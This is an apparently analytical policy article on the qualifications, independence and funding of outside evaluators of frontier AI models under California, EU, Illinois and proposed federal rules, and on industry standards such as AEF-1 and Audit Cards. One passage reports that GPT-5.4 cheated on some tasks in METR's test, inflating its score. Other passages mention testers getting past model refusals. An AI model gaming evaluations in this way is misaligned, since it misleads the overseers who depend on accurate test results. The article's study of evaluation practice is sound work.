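The law leaves the agency to define "sufficient". The agency originally had until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria, along with procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. An executive order on September 18 moved the date for the application requirements and criteria to May 1, 2027, and set a deadline of December 1, 2027 for key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

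An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but doesn't remove the incentive to keep a repeat client happy. If a developer pays $500,000 for an assessment every year, the evaluator gets this year's fee whatever it finds, but could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has acknowledged that contracts between evaluators and the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest.

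SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and the main legal incentive to do so is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests such an audit could still reduce a company's liability.

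### What changed in the drafting

Under an early version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have protected developers against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Lawmakers later removed that protection. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, so it had a stake in the rules it was proposing.

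By the summer of 2026 the bill now centred on a seven-member commission that would write standards for AI audits and criteria for IVOs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), two seats were for AI businesses, one large and one small, and the others were for an academic who studies AI safety, an accountant, the attorney general, a representative of civil society and a representative of workers. Originally, the governor would have appointed nearly all of them. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to share that power, and the bill's author agreed to let legislative leaders choose the members representing workers and civil society.

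The final law dropped the commission. Instead, the Government Operations Agency does the work itself and consults "as appropriate" with any of a long list of groups, including consumer, labour and civil society organisations. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Inviting workers and civil society groups is optional.

The agency's criteria will help determine what IVOs look for. An engineer and a warehouse worker might both want a reliable audit of a scheduling system but disagree about which failures to test for. Two of the seven seats on a commission would have given workers a say in the criteria, though not control over them. The agency can still invite workers to take part.

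Lawmakers also relaxed the financial rule. A late draft of SB 813 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses, the same phrase as in the European Code. The final version drops the word "financial" and adds the sentence that allows payment at market rates. An IVO must still make sure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. But the evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer might well be acceptable in California, though it would struggle to meet the European definition.

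AB 1405 originally barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within a year of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year. Both bars were meant to prevent collusion, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are conducting the audit. It also narrows the bar on former employees. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the company and had a material role in the matter under audit.

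An evaluator could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the developer days later. The earlier bar would have prevented this, but a small field would have lost some people who move between developers and evaluators. The draft also had to override California's general ban on agreements that restrict whom people can work for. A shorter waiting period might have been a reasonable compromise.

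The disclosure rules also became weaker. An earlier draft required auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge them, and to supply documents supporting any claims about accuracy. Auditors now only have to list standards and describe the basis for those claims, and they may redact trade secrets. This makes it harder for outsiders to compare auditors, and allowing that comparison was one of the main reasons for a public registry.

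### Can a registry work without standards?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. At a hearing in July 2025, its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "will breed distrust", according to *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of the meeting. In a letter with other industry groups, the Chamber also argued that auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct, and called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

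Supporters answered that the bill made auditors accountable without forcing anyone to have an audit. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the hearing that it was "a good first step". Oakland Privacy, another supporter, thought a single public list would help companies find an AI auditor if they had never hired one. The Alliance for Secure AI argued in 2026 that the lack of reliable standards for who is qualified was itself a reason to pass the two bills, which would begin to build those standards.

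The Chamber seems right about the registry considered on its own. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but for many AI systems no such standards are available. Auditors must print their registration number on all their advertising. The agency has to explain on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the advertisements need not carry that warning, so some customers will probably mistake the number for an endorsement.

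That argument supports adding standards more clearly than it supports having no registry. The registry offers two protections that an unregulated market lacks: anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency may adopt further professional standards as they develop.

In 2026 the Chamber also objected to the proposed commission, which would have written the missing standards. It argued that no seven people could understand healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and it preferred established standards organisations that bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber was right that seven people could not understand every field, but they could have relied on specialist working groups. Its preference for established organisations is harder to defend for AI, because a standard that takes several years to write may be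 published after the models it describes have gone out of use.

### Illinois, Connecticut and Washington

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but no state authority designates them.

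In practice the developer will be the first to judge an auditor's competence, much as in Europe. The Assembly committee notes that Illinois requires each audit report to name the people involved, describe the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. State officials can see the full report, which someone with the right knowledge could use to challenge a poor choice of auditor. The public will see only a summary, which the developer must publish.

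The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would both officially recognise auditors and require large frontier developers to hire them. Illinois has only a hiring requirement, and California is preparing only a system of recognition. Under the federal draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

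Connecticut has a pilot programme under its SB 5, and Ohio has considered a bill to create IVOs. TechNet, a technology industry group, cited both when it opposed SB 813, warning that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice in different states. Evaluators could have a similar problem if each state required a separate application, and small organisations would struggle most with the paperwork.

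### What California's experts recommended

Newsom's executive order also set up a group of experts to propose changes to the new system. Its members were professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The governor released their recommendations on November 18, 2026. The group wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

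CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that California would also license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The group suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own. At a hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

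Assigning evaluators would do more for independence than any of the conflict-of-interest rules now in force, because evaluators could write a harsh report without risking their next contract. The quality of the state's list would also matter much more. A developer that has to accept an unsuitable evaluator may waste weeks of testing time, and officials who can't judge technical skill might assign the best-known names. The group's proposals are not law, and the legislature can take up new bills from December 7.

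### Four applicants

Four hypothetical applicants want to evaluate AI models. The first is a biologist with a PhD in biosecurity who has never tested a model. The second is a self-taught security tester with no degree and three years' paid work, some of it spent attacking public chatbots. The third is a licensed Californian accounting firm that knows how to audit internal controls but employs no AI testers. The fourth is a small team in Nairobi that understands how criminals defraud users of mobile-money services, which let customers send and receive money by phone. The team has tested whether public chatbots would help with such fraud, but has never worked for a developer.

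The table shows how they might fare. The last column is partly guesswork, because California has not yet published its criteria for IVOs.

| Applicant | Member of an evaluation team (EU) | External evaluator (EU) | Registered auditor (California) | IVO (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity PhD | Yes, through the PhD | No, lacks evaluation experience | Can register, but would need auditing skills | Unlikely alone |
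| Self-taught security tester | Yes, through three years' work | Possibly, with better security arrangements | Can register, but would need auditing skills | Possible |
| Accounting firm | Not without specialists | Not without specialists | Yes, on easier terms | Only with technical staff |
| Nairobi fraud team | Yes, if the fraud counts as a systemic risk | Possibly, on the same condition and with better security | Can register, but would need auditing skills | Possible |

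The biologist can join a European evaluation team immediately, but she would not meet the experience requirement if she worked alone as an external evaluator. That seems right, because she may know which laboratory steps are dangerous without knowing how to get past a model's refusal to describe them. A developer could then mistake her failure to get those answers for evidence that the model is safe. She could solve this problem by joining an organisation that already has testers.

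The security tester has no degree, but three years in a relevant field is enough for Appendix 3.4, and attacking chatbots provides some experience of model evaluation. A developer might still doubt that one person working from home can keep the details of an unreleased model safe.

Europe and California treat accounting firms differently. Under Europe's Code, a firm that knows nothing about the risk doesn't qualify, even if it has good procedures and handles confidential files carefully. In California, accounting firms have the easiest route onto the registry because the state's covered audits are about internal controls. Both approaches make sense for the work they cover, but customers may mistake a registered accountant's report on a company's procedures for evidence that its model is safe.

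The Nairobi team's qualifications matter only if the Code covers the risk it studies. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Persuading thousands of people to send money to a stranger could count as harmful manipulation, and developers must also look for other risks, including risks to economic security. But a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market. If the victims are all in Kenya, a developer could conclude that the team's expertise is irrelevant, however good it is. The team would then have to argue that the same methods would work on Europeans.

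Neither California law has a residence requirement, and SB 813 refers to the risks of AI systems in general, so the team could apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). Nobody is required to hire an IVO, so the team would then need to find a developer that wanted to know about mobile-money fraud.

Even if all these applicants had a relevant doctorate, their eligibility would change very little. The biologist already has one, and the security tester qualifies for a team without one. A doctorate would help the accounting firm join a European team, but it would not qualify any of the applicants as an external evaluator.

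If each had instead spent a year doing paid evaluations for a developer, and had a secure place to do them, the biologist and the security tester would probably qualify as external evaluators. So would the Nairobi team, if its subject counted. The accounting firm might also qualify, because it would have had to hire specialists. Under the European rules, lacking evaluation experience and security is a much bigger barrier than lacking a degree.

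Applicants may not need a developer's help to get past that barrier. They can gain experience on public chatbots or on open models that anyone can download, and the Code doesn't require them to have tested an unreleased model. They could also publish a method that others adopt. But a developer choosing between two competent applicants has good reason to prefer the one who tested its previous model and already has a secure connection to its systems. If developers usually choose that way, few newcomers will become evaluators, even if the formal rule is open to them.

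Security is expensive for a small team, but developers have good reasons to require it. After the incidents of July 2026, few would want an unknown tester to run a hacking exercise on a home computer. Even experienced evaluators can have security failures, as Irregular's lapse showed. A developer or a public body could lend newcomers a secure place to work, which would help them qualify without lowering the standard. The Code requires developers to give external evaluators access and other resources, but evaluators must qualify before they can claim this support.

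## Standards and credentials proposed by evaluators and researchers

California has yet to define "sufficient technical expertise", and Europe's Code doesn't specify how much experience an external evaluator needs. Evaluators and academics have been writing their own standards, which may fill these gaps. Under AB 1405, auditors must already follow recognised industry standards where any exist. So far the proposals deal mostly with independence and working conditions, and much less with skill.

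### AEF-1

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that Conrad Stosz chairs, and dates from December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation and doesn't rate evaluators, so the same team could meet the standard when it tests one developer's model and miss it with the next. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the main conditions:

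- access to the model, at minimum through open-ended queries and ideally including its internal workings;
- enough computing power for exploratory and repeated tests, and enough time to be thorough;
- analytic autonomy, meaning that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results;
- transparency about methods.

These conditions affect what a test can find. Suppose a model can break into a bank's network in 2% of attempts. If the evaluators can make only ten attempts, there is an 82% chance that all ten fail and the model looks harmless. With 100 attempts, the chance that they all fail drops to 13%. Open-ended queries let the evaluators change their approach after an attempt nearly succeeds, which they couldn't do with a fixed list of approved questions. Analytic autonomy lets them open their report with the break-ins, even if the company would rather stress the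 98% of attempts that failed.

Other clauses bar the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate family members do, should also take no part in evaluating it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same rule for verification bodies.

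AEF-1 lists Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster and Michael Chen of METR, and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among its authors. Transluce's invitation to the Forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes Stosz as a former acting director of the US government's CAISI. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Staff from all three helped write the standard, so their adoption is weak evidence that it appeals to anyone else. SecureBio applies its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, to every model assessment it does.

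The checklist requires evaluators to state whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Joe Bak-Coleman criticizes this rule in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), pointing out that someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. When METR assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed this itself, although the checklist did not require it to.

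AEF-1 also has no explicit rule against control by a competitor. If OpenAI controlled an organisation that was evaluating Anthropic, the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it, but the clause on control wouldn't disqualify it. Such an evaluator might judge Anthropic too harshly. Bak-Coleman adds that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

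Most of these gaps look easy to close. If evaluators had to disclose their last four years of employment, a former OpenAI employee could still test OpenAI's models, but readers could decide how much that matters. Disclosure would do much less to address the fear of losing access, because nearly every evaluator who needs a developer's permission has it.

AEF-1 would probably help small evaluators that developers have already let in, who can cite it when asking for more time. None of the conditions listed above requires a degree or a previous contract. But as Adan and colleagues observe, AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access to be assessed, and it does not help a team that developers ignore. If readers come to treat AEF-1 as a mark of quality, that team's reports will look worse through no fault of its own. The rule on shares is also harder on small organisations. A group of three may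 have to turn down the work if one member holds shares, whereas a group of 30 can easily replace that person.

### The September 2026 letter

On September 18, 2026, the Forum responded to developers' promises to embed evaluators by publishing an open letter about the terms. The Forum's website listed more than 100 signatories, and Jefferson Public Radio later reported more than 200. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI.

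The signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control. They say frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. This seems to exclude Accenture, whose appointment Anthropic announced the same day, unless Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's products is too small to count as "significant".

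They also want each company to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and release their findings, subject to a time-limited process for redacting things like trade secrets and security details. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or cutting off their funding. Evaluators should also get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

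If developers accepted all these demands, a good evaluator would be much harder to mislead. Requiring several organisations would create openings for newcomers, especially in fields the established groups don't cover, but the demand for access would work against them because a company will be selective about whom it gives the access of a senior employee. The letter's signatories partly recognise this problem and also ask companies to give independent researchers broader forms of access. They call for "deep relevant technical expertise" but don't say how anyone would check for it.

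### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to publish with every evaluation. It covers the auditors' expertise and background (including their record of earlier evaluations), what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the company chose them, who paid, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Auditors worried about privacy can report their background anonymously and as a group.

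Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this evaluators already disclosed in 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each report 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The scores measure only disclosure, so a badly run test could score high if the report described it fully.

| Topic | Average score (out of 2) |
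|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Twelve of the reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. The seven reports in the sample from METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute all scored zero for selection and payment. These organizations are some of the best-known outside evaluators, and who chose and paid the evaluators matters more for outsiders than for a developer's own staff. Practice has since improved, at least at METR, which now includes an AEF-1 checklist in some of its reports.

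Audit cards wouldn't exclude anyone, because they set no minimum qualifications. A self-taught tester could write that she has no degree but has found 40 serious flaws in public chatbots, and readers could weigh that. A newcomer would have to disclose having no record, and could lose work as a result. But companies that hire evaluators presumably ask about their record anyway, so the cards would mainly help readers, who often can't find this information now.

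### Levels of audit and pools of auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They consider this the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

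For example, a company might tell its auditors that staff use a powerful unreleased model only under close monitoring. At AAL-1, the auditors might have to take the company's word for this. At AAL-2, they could interview staff and read the monitoring records. At AAL-4, they could also verify that nobody had falsified the records. The levels therefore describe the audit rather than the auditor, since even an excellent auditor could offer only AAL-1 to a company that shared very little.

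To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for cooling-off periods. Someone who leaves a developer would have to wait before auditing, which reduces the risk that they will protect old colleagues or their own past decisions. An auditor would also have to wait before joining a developer, so that a favourable report could not lead straight to a job.

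AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment does neither. But a waiting period would leave the field with fewer available evaluators than disclosure would. METR already struggles to hire enough researchers, and many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at frontier companies. California's lawmakers dropped a one-year wait from AB 1405. One compromise would apply the wait only to audits of a person's former employer and let them audit its competitors if they hold no shares in the industry.

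The most promising idea for newcomers is the consortium. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction or self-harm. They suggest that several organisations share an audit, or that one subcontracts parts of it, because few have experts in all four areas. The biologist in the earlier example, who had never tested a model, could then contribute to an audit without running it, though she would still need an established organisation to invite her.

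Other parts of the plan would favour large organisations. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. That makes sense for products that change every few weeks, but it requires staff who can start work at short notice. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. A lower tier could help small groups enter the field, as long as it leads to real work.

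Several people worked on more than one of these proposals, so a regulator shouldn't count their shared views as independent opinions, though those views may well be right. Stosz, Foster and Chen helped to write both AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Stosz, Foster and Brundage all signed the September letter. *Audit Cards* has four authors, two of whom, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

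### Testing the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues go furthest in saying how evaluators could prove their skill. They propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential based on proficiency tests like those used in forensics. An accredited body would run the tests. Some would be unannounced where feasible, because people may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

It is difficult to hide a test from an evaluator who is assessing a famous developer's new model, but parts of the job would allow it. Suppose an evaluator has to read 500 conversations and mark the ones in which a chatbot gave dangerous help. The examiner could secretly add 20 more that are known to contain such help. If the evaluator catches 17, the best estimate is that they catch 85% of dangerous answers. With only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 62% and 97%, so the examiner would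 need to repeat the exercise before distinguishing between evaluators with similar scores. The test would also cover only dangers the examiner already knows about.

Certificates would expire, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a privacy credential from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that holders must renew every two years. They also note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a two-year certificate would span roughly a dozen releases from each laboratory. A yearly test of new methods would be more useful, though more expensive for evaluators.

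A separate body, either a government agency or a standalone institution, would then designate organisations for specific kinds of work, partly on the basis of their staff's certificates. An organisation qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be qualified to test AI systems' hacking abilities. This limit would help protect the public from well-known evaluators working outside their specialty, a danger that Collins and Evans warned about. If no single organisation had all the necessary skills, a consortium could qualify, with one member accountable for all of its work.

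This could be the most generous of the proposals for people without conventional credentials. A self-taught tester who can find hidden flaws would pass, and the fraud specialists in Nairobi could qualify for fraud alone. Kalkar and colleagues would also scale the paperwork to an organisation's size and set aside money for new entrants. But fees, renewals and separate certificates for each sector could easily become another barrier. If established evaluators write all the exam questions, candidates will also have to learn to test models the way those evaluators do.

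### Certificates that already exist

Kalkar and colleagues state that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist. Some related ones do. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its use of AI. The IAPP certifies individuals as Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals. Europe's Code lists qualifications for evaluators, and the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

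None of these shows that someone can test a frontier model. A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to tell whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and follows its own procedures. But it could correctly certify a company that tests every model before release, even if the tests are too weak to find anything. The IAPP certificate concerns governance, so it is better evidence that someone understands the rules for AI than that they can get a model to reveal a dangerous ability. Kalkar and colleagues would use it as a template for the evaluators' credential, which suggests that they don't think it already serves that purpose. No institution examines people against the criteria in the Code's list.

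The claim therefore holds for people who test models but is too broad for AI auditing in general. The existing certificates would be useful for the part of an audit that covers a company's procedures, but a customer who sees "certified AI auditor" may assume that the holder has tested the model.

### Who should pay

Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating industry as a warning about financial incentives. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get a AAA grade from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades. When the housing market collapsed, so did the securities and their ratings. The government's official recognition of these agencies didn't prevent the failure and may have made investors less careful.

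The comparison with AI isn't exact. Banks wanted a high grade because it helped them sell a security. Developers can usually release a model without anyone's approval, so they have less reason to shop around. That would change if a law made release depend on a passing grade. Evaluators also face pressures other than payment. METR, for example, takes no fees from AI companies but still depends on them for access.

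Assigning evaluators would deal with both problems. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and the administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

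This kind of funding has precedents. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that support the government's review of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. A voluntary version would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool their money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. However, companies can stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and the board still relies on Meta for further money.

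Developers have an interest in continuing to contract with evaluators directly. A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate", to confirm a company's own findings or add expertise it lacks. The best practical argument for direct contracts is speed. If a laboratory releases a model every two months, it has about 42 working days between releases. A proper evaluation takes 20 of them, and an open competition for each job could use up most of the rest. An evaluator that already has a contract and a secure connection can start the same day. But the administrator could remove most of the delay by assigning evaluators a year in advance. And evaluators don't necessarily get the time that direct contracts save. SecureBio, for example, got four days with Astra.

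A more serious objection is that companies and auditors may do as little as possible when the law requires an audit. A developer that asks for a test usually wants to know the answer and has reason to help the evaluator find it, whereas one that pays a compulsory fee may want only the certificate. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation will be reduced to streamlined checklists, though their payment rule could contribute to this by rewarding evaluators for following the approved plan. An evaluator who noticed something strange halfway through could change the plan, but would have to document and justify the change.

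Kalkar and colleagues propose to deter evaluators from making only a minimal effort by having the designating body inspect a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, and consider the results when it assigns future work. This should work better than hoping that developers reward rigour, and economists have tested a similar arrangement in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. However, inspectors would need enough skill to recognise a lazy evaluation, and they would come from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators.

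The fund could widen that pool, because a new team could win work without knowing anyone at a developer. Kalkar and colleagues want the administrator to rotate assignments or hold open competitions, so that established evaluators don't get all the work. But if past inspections count towards future work, new teams start at a disadvantage. Reserving some lower-risk evaluations for first-time applicants would let them build a record.

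## Whom AI developers choose to evaluate their models

Frontier developers choose their own evaluators, since no fund or administrator assigns evaluators to them yet. In the little they have published about how they choose, they stress knowledge of the subject, sound methods and good security, but do not ask for a degree or a certificate.

### What developers look for

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, said in 2025 that to be effective, an outside assessor needs rigorous methods and expertise in the risk, and must show that it can handle confidential material responsibly before it receives any. It said that few organisations could do work that was both rigorous and secure, and that few people combined deep knowledge of a subject like biology with the skill to draw out a model's full abilities. It named METR and Apollo Research as examples of outside groups with their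 own methods.

The security requirement is reasonable but hard on newcomers, because the most convincing evidence that a team can protect a developer's secrets is a record of having done so.

The choice of evaluator also depends on the task. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, in which a team such as METR applies its own methods to an early version of a model, from methodology reviews, in which outsiders check OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. The main experiment was to retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment for that. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

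OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of experts a version that refused nothing, let them invent biological scenarios and asked them to score how useful the model's guidance was. This is probably the easiest way for someone like the biologist in the earlier example, who had never tested a model, to become an evaluator. But the experts have little authority over the evaluation's design beyond choosing the scenarios. They answer OpenAI's survey, and OpenAI decides what their answers mean for the release.

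OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains what a good evaluation report should contain but sets no qualifications for evaluators. Evaluators should state exactly what claim they are testing, describe the "harness" (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry), and check for anything that could distort the score. Catching such a distortion is better evidence of competence than a list of degrees. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

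The playbook also shows that competent evaluation can be expensive. In one hacking test, Britain's AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million tokens. Even a skilled team would have underestimated the danger if it could afford only the smaller budget.

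OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. That makes sense, since many users will run the model that way. But an evaluator who relies heavily on the developer's advice on testing is more likely to miss whatever the developer missed.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared how eight developers used outside evaluators for models available in 2025. Much of its information came from the companies' survey answers. The institute did not say how long Anthropic's outside evaluators had for testing, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a period of a week or less.

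| Developer and model | Outside evaluators it named | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | A week or less | Evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, AI Security Institute, Microsoft's red team | Two to three weeks | Evaluators, after company review; no review for tests of the released model |
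| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Google staff write the report |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body | Not given | Evaluators, without review once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

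The two developers that reported the longest access, Google DeepMind and xAI, did not name their evaluators. Access of up to five weeks is generous, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators were competent. OpenAI allowed less time but named nine organisations, whose records readers can look up.

Developers used the same evaluators again in 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both done in partnership with the developers. OpenAI says Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute both tested GPT-5.5.

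Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that can be used to compare how much these evaluators could see. With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model queries and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data. "White-box" access lets them inspect and change all the internal workings.

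These differences can determine whether an evaluator finds anything. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. A grey-box tester could read the 0.1% probability from a single query.

The deepest access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported was still black-box by this classification. Some of their evaluators used versions without safety filters or refusal training, which are very useful for finding dangerous abilities, but they could still look for those abilities only by prompting the models.

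Evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't build new tests or rerun the ones that fail. SecureBio's four days with Astra suggest that the time allowed had not improved much by 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Such short notice also favours established organisations, since a new team would spend most of that time hiring people and setting up software.

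Evaluators who test an unreleased model for OpenAI sign a non-disclosure agreement and need written approval before publishing. Under contract excerpts released by OpenAI, confidential information includes the model's outputs, the evaluator's own work and the contract's terms. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published after such a review. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for withholding approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

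Evaluators accept these terms because they have little choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an organisation turned down a five-day test on principle, the developer would probably release the model anyway, with one fewer outside test. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

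### Evaluators inside the companies

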